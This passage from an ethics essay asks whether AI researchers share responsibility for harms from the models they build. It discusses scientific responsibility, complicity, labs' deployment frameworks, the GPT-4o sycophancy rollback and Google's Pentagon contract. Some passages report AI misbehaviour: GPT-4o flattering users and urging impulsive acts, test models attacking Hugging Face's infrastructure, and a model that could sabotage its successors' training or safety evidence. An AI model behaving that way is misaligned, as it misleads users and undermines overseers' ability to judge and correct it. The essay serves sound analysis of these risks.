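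Another reply is that an imperfect institution can be legitimate, and that its leaders can admit its flaws without undermining that legitimacy. Members of parliament who campaign for a fairer voting system still pass valid laws in the meantime. If admitting a defect made an institution illegitimate, only complacent institutions would be legitimate. That is surely right about parliaments, but a parliament also has standing because people elected it, even if they did so under the old system. A company's standing to endanger outsiders would have to come mainly from the law that governs it. Amodei's essay doesn't cast doubt on Anthropic's right to sell subscriptions, but he does complain that the law is inadequate on the question of endangering outsiders.

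Better law may be slow to arrive. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Federal legislation has largely stalled, Stanton reports, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Meanwhile, Ruth leaves the question of how much danger is acceptable to her company's leaders, who ask the government for binding limits, and the president tells the companies to police themselves. Ruth can't say that others are deciding the question, because they are asking someone else to decide it.

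### Ownership and control

A lab might make up for some of this by giving control to people who don't profit from its risks. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic also designed a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of its board.

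Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so its directors now answer to a much larger group of investors, who can see the share price fall on the day the company delays a model. The trust gives the directors some protection, because shareholders who dislike a delay can't simply vote out the directors the trustees chose. Under the trust's original terms, though, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Outsiders have no comparable power. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to make a public benefit corporation's directors balance interests as the law requires. Someone the company endangers may be one of the people whose interests the directors must consider, but she can't sue them for failing to do so unless she owns enough stock.

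Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company that builds its models. The foundation held only about 26 percent of the shares at the time, but it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI has not yet gone public, and Basu reports that Altman, its chief executive, said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently thinks public shareholders could make such decisions harder, which is a reason to look closely at how Anthropic's trust performs with public shareholders.

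These structures help to meet Raz's test because leaders who don't gain from a risk are more likely to judge it well, which gives Ruth more reason to defer to them. They do less to meet the demands of Simmons, Applbaum or Cordelli, because the public doesn't choose Anthropic's trustees or the foundation's directors. However, the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions, including that the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. Voters in those two states therefore have an indirect say in how OpenAI treats a danger that also extends to people elsewhere.

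## The argument that research is neutral and users bear the responsibility

Ruth might defend her work without appealing to her company's permission. If research is morally neutral, and people who misuse a model are responsible for the misuse, then her work needs no permission, and it hardly matters whether her employer is legitimate. This is the strong reading of the premise that building a model is not itself a wrongful contribution.

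People who argue this way usually treat three separate claims as one. The first is that knowledge has no moral character, since facts are true or false but never good or evil. The second is that tools have no moral character either, so a model has no more values of its own than a knife does. The third is that when someone freely decides to do harm with a researcher's work, that person is responsible for the harm and the researcher is not. The third does not follow from the second, since selling a knife to a would-be murderer is wrong even if knives have no values.

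### Bridgman's defence of scientific freedom

The claim about knowledge is the easiest to believe. The physics of nuclear fission is the same in a power station as in a bomb, and nobody can choose what is true. A 1956 article in Physics Today quotes the maxim that there is "no such thing as a bad fact, if it is a true fact". Scientists also can't foresee every use of a discovery, so they would find very little if they only did research they were sure would turn out well.

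But researchers can act wrongly even when the facts involved are morally neutral. It is wrong to tell a burglar a neighbour's door code, for example, even though there is nothing wrong with the number itself.

The best-known defence of scientists against this kind of reproach is "Scientists and Social Responsibility", a 1947 essay by Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946. His former student Robert Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physicists "have known sin". Bridgman disagreed, telling *Time*, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

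Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, explains that Bridgman was rejecting one particular obligation, the duty to ensure that society uses scientific discoveries well. If scientists had this duty, society would have a right to demand that they fulfil it and to punish them if they didn't. He thought such a right had no place in a free society, whose members owe one another non-interference but not their labour. He also thought the duty would cripple science, because understanding nature takes everything a person has. In his view, control over inventions such as atomic energy should come from politicians and policymakers, who can decide what research to fund and which industries to regulate. He had already told a Harvard audience in October 1945 that the government was responsible for the bomb, according to the student newspaper report *Prof. Bridgman Asks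 Agreement on Bomb* (1945).

The obligation he rejected is very demanding, since no scientist could guarantee that other people will use her results well. Ruth's friend is asking only whether she should help create a danger she can see coming. A person can have a duty not to do that without having a duty to supervise the whole of society.

Bridgman's own conduct was also less detached than his essay. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under enormous pressure, and Jalloh finds that this kind of work contributed directly to the design of the implosion bomb. In March 1946 Bridgman wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the nuclear tests planned at Bikini Atoll. He worried that the scientists might have only a weak argument that the bomb wouldn't make the ocean explode. He feared that the public might suppress science altogether if it later learned that they had taken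 such a chance without doing everything possible to rule it out. That concerned him more than an exploding ocean, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men". His motive was unusual, but he plainly expected physicists to check whether their experiment would destroy the world.

Jalloh sees no contradiction, because a scientist may consider such things voluntarily, as a citizen or out of self-interest. He reads Bridgman as saying that science is a project an individual takes up to understand the world, and that only the values of that project, such as intellectual honesty, can justify a scientific judgement. He compares this to chess, where a player may make a weak move to teach a beginner but can't justify the move that way as a chess player.

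This resembles Russell's filter, and it supports a sensible rule. When Ruth measures how well her model predicts text, her fears about the model should not affect the number she records. But the rule doesn't settle whether she should train the model. A chess player whose opponent collapses has no reason *as a chess player* to leave the board, but should still call an ambulance. Jalloh himself accepts that responsibility for applications exists. He places it outside science proper, but Ruth can still bear it because she isn't only a scientist.

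### Douglas on the price of handing the duty over

The most influential reply to Bridgman is the philosopher Heather Douglas's *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). It starts by distinguishing the general responsibilities everyone has from the role responsibilities that come with a position. Roles usually add to a person's duties. A new parent, for example, acquires duties to her child and keeps her old ones. Defence lawyers are an exception, since they may keep quiet about a client's past crimes. Douglas thinks this exception works only because a rigid adversarial system gives other people the job of uncovering crime.

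The relevant general duty is not to be reckless or negligent. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Douglas calls people reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one unknowingly but should have known better. Suppose a landowner burns the brush off a dry field and the fire spreads. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control it, and reckless if he thought about it and went ahead without caring. People are usually expected to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to most people because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with one another.

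Ruth already worries about the danger, so the charge against her would be recklessness. That leaves open whether the risk is unreasonable and whether someone else has taken over the duty to consider it.

Bridgman's appeal to the value of knowledge doesn't remove the duty. Douglas points out that biochemical tests on children would teach us a great deal, but nobody thinks this justifies them. She adds that outsiders can't control everything that matters, because researchers make some important choices while adjusting a method or interpreting data, and the published report may not mention them. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb in 1945, Bethe investigated whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, and concluded that it couldn't. Only people immersed in the project could have thought of the question and answered it.

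Other people could take over the duty in principle, but they would have to follow the research at every stage where the researchers make choices, and have the authority to change those choices. Approving a plan at the start would not be enough, since studies rarely go as planned. Douglas concludes that oversight this thorough "would obliterate scientific autonomy". Scientists who want to keep control of their work therefore have to think about its consequences themselves.

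Many labs would like to avoid Douglas's choice. Three weeks into a training run, for example, Ruth might find that the model is learning chemistry more slowly than forecast and add more chemistry papers to the data. The committee that approves releases won't meet for two months, so if Ruth doesn't consider what a model that is better at chemistry might help people do, nobody will until the model can already help them do it. The company could assign the run a safety reviewer who can reverse her changes. Ruth could then leave much more to others, but she would have less freedom and the run would take longer. A lab that tells its researchers they may try whatever works and somebody else will deal with the consequences is promising them both the freedom and the relief from responsibility that Douglas says they must choose between.

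Companies face the same choice. A lab that wants to keep starting training runs without a regulator's permission is asking to decide for itself what to train, so it keeps the duty to consider the possible consequences and can't claim that legislators or customers have taken that duty over.

Douglas may make the choice sound starker than it is. She accepts that scientists can share part of the burden, as they do with the boards that review experiments on human subjects. A lab could require Ruth to consult a reviewer only about changes likely to affect dangerous abilities. That seems reasonable, though Ruth will usually have to identify those changes herself.

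Another difficulty is that Ruth is an employee, with less autonomy to lose than a Harvard professor. Her manager may set her targets and overrule her methods every week. But controlling her work to keep it on schedule doesn't make the manager responsible for thinking about the danger, so Ruth may have given up the autonomy Douglas describes without being relieved of that responsibility. Whether anyone has taken it over depends on the four conditions for handing a question over.

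In *The collective responsibilities of science*, Politi (2024) worries that individual scientists get no guidance on how to rank their duty to produce knowledge against their duties to society. He argues that science can reconcile these duties collectively, which would ease the burden on each scientist, provided the collective actually fulfils them. Official opinion has meanwhile moved away from Bridgman's view. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, Douglas (2021) reports that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities tie social responsibility to the freedom to do research, whereas earlier ones treated the two as opposed.

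### Whether tools have values

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote in a 2025 document that "the technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application." *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) opens with this quotation.

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, defends the same view in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He argues that values belong to people, and that someone who inspects a gun or its blueprint finds only metal, lines and measurements. Even if people's values did get into the things they make, he adds, so many people with their own aims shape any large artefact that nobody could say which values were the artefact's own. The view has practical appeal because only a person can be held responsible for a shooting.

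Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) is the classic statement of the opposing view. His most famous example is the bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to a biographer, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, couldn't easily reach his beaches. Winner also thought that some technologies call for a particular kind of social order, such as the strict chain of command that an atomic bomb needs.

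The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story about the bridges, partly because the rules kept buses off the parkways anyway. Winner's point doesn't depend on that story. A flight of steps at the door of a town hall keeps out people in wheelchairs, no matter who uses the building or what the architect intended.

Pitt could accept this and say that the steps merely have effects, while any values involved are the architect's. But that reply is all Ruth's friend needs for his argument, because if the values behind a design belong to the designers, they can be asked about them. Pitt's view assigns responsibility to people rather than objects, and those people include the ones who built the object.

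The comparison with a knife is especially weak for a finished AI model, because its developer has to decide how it should treat the person using it, and a knife maker has no such decision to make. Alongside DeepSeek's sentence, Finke and Casper quote Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, in which Anthropic asks for even-handedness, and OpenAI's specification, in which OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. They also report that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies', which a neutral tool would not do.

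Ruth might answer that her base model comes before all this and the post-training team adds the values. That is partly true, but she chooses the model's training data, so she has some influence on whether it becomes better at poetry or at finding security holes in software.

### Another person's free choice

The claim about free choices is more serious, because morality and law both contain a similar principle. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between an earlier act and a harm if the later actor meant to exploit the situation. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

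The English case of *R v Kennedy* (2007) shows how far responsibility can shift to the user. Simon Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to another man, who injected himself and died. Supplying heroin is a crime, but the House of Lords ruled that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug. The ruling reflects a good principle, that if we hold people responsible for what they choose to do, we can't blame every act on whoever made it possible. Otherwise a chemistry teacher would have to answer for every pupil who made a bomb.

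*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) reached the opposite result. A decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and took jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable even though the thief had chosen freely, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

Together these cases show that the argument from free choice applies only if the earlier person had no duty to guard against the later choice. If AI developers have a duty to take precautions against criminals, a criminal's free choice doesn't cancel it. Ruth hoped the argument would settle whether she has such a duty, but she would have to show that she has none before she could use it.

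Blaming the criminal doesn't rule out blaming others. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish several senses of responsibility, of which causal responsibility is the most general. A person is causally responsible for a harm if her act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce it, even if it wasn't the main cause. If an attacker relies on what Ruth's model can do, her training run may well meet this test despite the attacker's own choice to cause harm. Whether she is morally responsible also depends on her knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues propose a similar approach to regulation, in which the business that uses an AI system would remain primarily responsible and its suppliers would be responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

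Sometimes no one freely chose to cause the harm. When models under internal testing attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, no criminal had directed them to do so. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. If that is right, a model's own action can't break the link between the harm and the people who trained and tested it. Ruth's defence is therefore weakest for harm that a model may cause by itself, the danger that worries many of her colleagues most.

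### Taking part in someone else's wrong

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally participate in what a group does are accountable for the harm the group causes, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. The city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed home, but each crew meant to play its part in the raid.

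Ruth means to help make a model that her company will use and sell. If the company thereby exposes strangers to a risk it has no right to impose, she participates in exposing them, and being one engineer among hundreds doesn't change that. Kutz's principle doesn't connect her to an attack on a hospital by somebody she has never heard of, because she doesn't mean to play a part in it. But she may still share in her employer's wrong, whether or not the attacker is also guilty.

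The principle needs a limit, or it would apply to every employee. The lab's cook also helps the company function. But the cook intends to feed people and would do the same job at a bank, whereas nobody could describe what Ruth intends at work without mentioning the model.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a person can be complicit without meaning to join in, as long as she knows, or should know, that she is contributing to somebody's wrongdoing. How serious her complicity is depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her contribution, and how much it contributes to the wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes her complicity worse. They discuss the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where leaders of the genocide took control and diverted some of the aid. The aid workers who stayed were helping murderers whose aims they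 detested, but they were also keeping thousands of innocent people alive.

Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity counts against an act but that a greater good may outweigh it, so their account resembles the balancing model. It is stricter on Ruth than Kutz's account because it can connect her to a stranger's attack if she should have expected attacks of that kind. It is also more generous, because it allows her to reply that the model's benefits justify her contribution. But that reply, like the argument that a rival would build something worse, means giving up "others decide deployment".

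### When no use is intended and many are foreseeable

General-purpose models are a difficult case for all these theories. A chemist who develops a nerve gas knows what it is for, but nobody at Ruth's company could list everything that people will do with its model, and most of it will be harmless.

American law gives this argument some support. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued three social media companies for aiding the Islamic State, which had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had made their services available to the general public, and the Court did not think this amounted to helping with the attack. A lab could say the same of a model that anyone can use. But the Court was deciding whether the companies had aided a terrorist act, not whether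 a builder had been careless about a danger.

Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for carelessness, so it doesn't matter that the decorator didn't know which thief would come. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 million users, that one in a million will try to use it for a serious attack, and that the safeguards stop 95 percent of those attempts. Ruth's colleagues can't name the attackers and don't want to help any of them, but they should expect to help about five. If four of the five would have managed just as well without the model, it adds one attack. If better safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempts, the model would help one attacker instead of five. With figures like these, the model may still be well worth releasing, but it is hard to say that its builders have nothing to do with the attacks.

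A model differs from a knife or a nerve gas because its builders can train it to refuse some requests, restrict who uses it, and watch for misuse. When a stranger gets its help with an attack, both the stranger and the company have therefore made choices, since the company decided how much effort to put into refusals. If the company publishes the model's files, it can also foresee that other people will be able to train the refusals away.

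Ruth doesn't train refusals, so she can fairly say that the 95 percent is mostly other people's work. But her choices affect how much damage the remaining 5 percent could do. If she leaves the most dangerous virology papers out of the training data, an attacker who gets past the safeguards may learn little from the model.

A researcher can't be negligent for failing to predict an ability that no reasonable colleague would have predicted. However, people who train large models know that surprises happen, so they can foresee that a new model may be able to do something nobody planned. That is a reason to test it early and keep it away from live systems until they have tested it.

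### What AI developers say about responsibility

For a long time, machine-learning researchers rarely discussed these questions in print. "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022), by Abeba Birhane and co-authors, examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The papers mostly cited values such as performance, efficiency and novelty as reasons for the work. Only 15 percent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed its potential for harm. These figures describe the field before 2020, when one of the two conferences began asking authors for a statement of broader impact. Leaving out harm also doesn't prove that the researchers thought it was someone else's responsibility, so interviews are better evidence of what they thought.

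Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that worked on AI for healthcare, paper mills, vehicles and other uses. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices took no account of it. Most of them worried about possible harm and had taken some steps to prevent it, but they left the main responsibility to the user, who was supposed to treat the system's suggestions critically. They also thought that users lacked the technical knowledge to benefit from seeing how the system worked. Six people are too few to show how common this attitude was, but it is flawed because users can't check a system responsibly if nobody thinks it worthwhile to explain it to them.

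For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and other practitioners, all but one of whom identified as men, in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

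People further along the chain said much the same. An engineer who assembled a translation demo from existing components did not accept full responsibility for the framework he had built on, and said the final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the service. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is a good way to write software, but it also encourages people to treat those affected by the software as outside their concern.

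If everyone in a chain reasons like this, nobody takes over the duty that Douglas describes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists shifting blame onto end users or the system itself among the conditions that make AI unaccountable.

Ruth has less excuse for not asking how customers use her model than many of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed. Several firms stood between those engineers and the final use, whereas a frontier lab often sells the models it trains, so the people who know how customers use Ruth's model may work on the next floor.

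More recent studies find that developers disagree. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, a developer named Divya said in 2021 that responsibility for bias didn't necessarily lie with any specific group, but then suggested that only developers who understood the data could remove the bias. Another developer, Manish, argued in 2023 that developers can't shift responsibility onto the data. A third participant, Paul, said there was no such thing as bias in an AI.

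*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that awareness of responsible AI has grown and that the work has become more routine and professional, but that practitioners often still lack the training and organisational support to do it well. So it is out of date to reply that nobody in the industry thinks about responsible AI, but people can still fairly complain that they lack the means to act on their concerns. Most of the studies relied on interviews and included Americans, and only nine included anyone from Asia, so they provide little evidence about the Chinese labs.

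Outside experts place responsibility much nearer to Ruth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them in a Delphi study, which consults a panel in successive rounds. They rated how responsible various groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly every risk, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5, and ratings for those who govern AI were similar. The people affected mostly got 2 or 3. The claim that responsibility lies mainly with users therefore has little support among people who study the risks, though these ratings concern developers as a group rather than single employees, and a panel's opinion can't settle a moral question.

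Engineers seem to find the claim less convincing away from work. One, who worked on a general-purpose AI framework, told Widder and Nafus it was hard when people asked what he did and then accused him of helping to kill people with drones. He wondered how involved he was, and admitted he couldn't call the accusation untrue, because armed forces had used AI for that. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software went and for what purpose.

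## Who decides on deployment inside AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks for handling dangerous models, which set out in varying detail who tests a model and who approves its use. Engineers at these labs can therefore look up some of what happens to their work, and Ruth can check her claim that others decide deployment. The people she relies on must be asked whether to deploy the model, and they need the relevant information, the power to say no, and freedom from the pressure she faces to say yes.

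### The published procedures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm" (death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage). This second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development.

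At OpenAI, staff test each new frontier model and report on its abilities and safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports.

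Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is built around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft a report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the report after that decision, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. This argument is close to "someone else will build something worse", and it seems sensible to require more people to approve a decision based on an argument that is so easy to abuse. The trust can also request an outside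 review of a report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) added these powers in April.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

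Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) details what the company tests. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework is much vaguer about who judges that argument, and refers at one point to "the appropriate governance function". In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team complains that the framework's new governance section doesn't identify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may have clear internal rules on these points, but outsiders can't check them.

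| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has the question | The chief executive or a delegate, for the tracked dangers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, for catastrophic risks | Somebody does, but the framework doesn't make clear who |
| They have the information | Reports on abilities and safeguards for each covered model | Regular Risk Reports, plus separate analyses of much more capable models | Test results, and a safety case at critical levels |
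| They can say no | Yes. The advisers can't, but the board can reverse a decision | Yes. The board and trust must also agree if the case depends on marginal risk | Unclear |
| They are under less pressure to say yes | Mostly not. The chief executive's team appoints the advisers | Mostly not. The trustees have no financial stake but usually hear afterwards | Unclear. Outsiders take part only as needed |

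All three companies meet the second condition fairly well for the dangers they have chosen to track. They meet the fourth condition least well. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executives have the clearest power to stop a launch, but they also have a great deal to gain from one. People under less pressure mostly advise or find out later. A chief executive may still decide well, but Ruth would then be relying on that person's character, and the procedure would add little.

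Competitors' actions can also influence the decision under these frameworks. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it announces this, stays more protective than the other company, and judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind likewise considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers protect them. These are reasonable things to weigh, but they mean that the acceptable level of risk can rise because a rival was careless, even though Ruth might imagine her company has fixed that level in advance.

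Employees have no vote on a release, but they can find out more than Ruth's answer to her friend suggests. OpenAI's staff may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisers' recommendation. Anthropic gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to all staff with regular clearance. Its employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can choose to report to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them quiet about safety. These reporting channels are mostly for breaches of the rules. An engineer who thinks the leadership followed every rule and still decided badly has less recourse, although Anthropic does pass colleagues' criticisms of a draft report to the people who decide.

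### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, praised their poor ideas, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

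Staff had run automated tests of the update's abilities and safety, and had given it to a small share of users while others kept the old version. The results were good. Experienced testers also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as flattery. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing flattery for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than a few testers' vague unease and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

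The decision looks worse given what the user trial measured. It showed whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, so good results were no evidence that the model wasn't flattering them. The testers' unease was the company's only evidence about the actual fault. The people who decided had the question before them and the power to say no. In a sense they also had the information, but they gave it too little weight because nobody could quantify it.

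The published frameworks also leave out harms like the one in this case. Flattery isn't one of the abilities that OpenAI tracks, and a flattering chatbot was unlikely to kill thousands of people. An engineer who told herself in April 2025 that the safety reviewers were dealing with the dangers would have been wrong about flattery, even though she was right about biological weapons.

OpenAI did change its process. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. This supports dividing up the work, since an organisation can learn from a mistake and protect every later release. But OpenAI could safely learn this way because the mistake was reversible, and restoring the old model took about a day.

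### Google's contract with the Pentagon

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 under an agreement that ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Hassabis later sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind under a semi-independent board, so that Google's need for profit would not control the most powerful AI built there, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. In 2018 Google published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. That year Hassabis, DeepMind and Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist, also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

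In February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new principles without the list. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on goals including national security. Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this can't be true, because Hassabis had just removed two prohibitions from them.

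Google's removal of its list of prohibited uses can be read more charitably, because the new principles keep a version of a general test from 2018, under which Google would proceed with a risky technology only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But removing the list still changed how Google decides. The list worked as what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, because the value of a weapons contract didn't count in its favour, however large it was. Google now weighs that value against the harm, so staff who had relied on the list have to rely on the judgement of whoever does the weighing.

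Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) describes how Alex Turner, a research scientist there, tried to stop Google from agreeing to the terms Anthropic had rejected. He organised a petition to Dean, which about 250 colleagues signed, and got Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. He also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, in which the chief scientist would choose a seven-member body to review government contracts. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days and could not veto it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any case where the leadership overrode its advice.

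Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google wouldn't sign. On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. One of them referred him to more junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He asked the two senior people to decide whether Hassabis should see the proposal again, but they never replied. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. Google signed one anyway. The press reported it on 27 April, and Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a group chat. According to Turner, the contract's wording that certain uses "should not" happen is not binding. He left on 9 June without another job.

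Google's managers reassured worried staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access". This normally means a customer sends requests to a model on the company's own servers, where the company can watch for abuse. Turner doubts that a military commander would send classified plans to Google. He guesses that Google instead installs a copy of the model inside a sealed military network. If so, "API access" would be an accurate description but would offer no protection against abuse.

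Hassabis gives a broader defence, that Google needs to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. He has also come to prefer trust between people to formal controls, because he thinks a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He would rather take part in the decisions himself. Turner replies that a person in that position would face the same pressure while owning shares in the company and liking his colleagues, and that nobody outside the room would learn what he argued for. Turner seems right as far as the fourth condition goes, because Hassabis may have good judgement but he isn't under less pressure than a board would be.

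Google could also argue that elected governments, not engineers, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Linda Keen left the question of medical isotopes to Parliament for a similar reason. The argument has force, since 600 employees have no mandate from the public either. Its weakness is that it relies on current law. Turner points out that legislators wrote the surveillance laws without modern AI in mind, so using AI to profile large numbers of people may be legal only because nobody has yet considered whether it should be.

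Turner's inference that Dean never threatened to resign is less secure. He reasons that a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least one binding term. But threats sometimes fail, and Turner's essay is one participant's account of conversations among several people. Dean did leave Google that August. Turner welcomed this as honouring the 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information connects the departure to the contract.

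The contract makes it true that "others decide", but in a way that should worry Ruth. Once a company has agreed to all lawful uses, military officers decide how the military uses the model, and Ruth can't learn from a lab's safety framework how they will decide. The company's own reviewers no longer have a say, and they may not know how the model is used. Turner mentions that Anthropic's chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, his company's model played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

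Turner also says he used to picture a "responsible" research scientist as someone who posts a tweet, sends a concerned message to a manager, and never writes to executives uninvited. He says he abandoned this picture in anger after federal agents shot and killed a man named Alex Pretti in January. He mentions no rule against writing to the chief executive, and when he finally wrote to Hassabis about his proposal, Hassabis answered. So some of the limits people attribute to their jobs may only be habits. Before Ruth concludes that it isn't her place to ask about deployment, she should consider whether anyone has ever told her so.

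### Where building and deployment merge

Ruth's claim assumes a point at which building stops and deployment starts, but companies use their models long before they sell them. Staff use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and check other models, so a model may be acting on real systems before customers can use it. One danger Anthropic plans for is that a model used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

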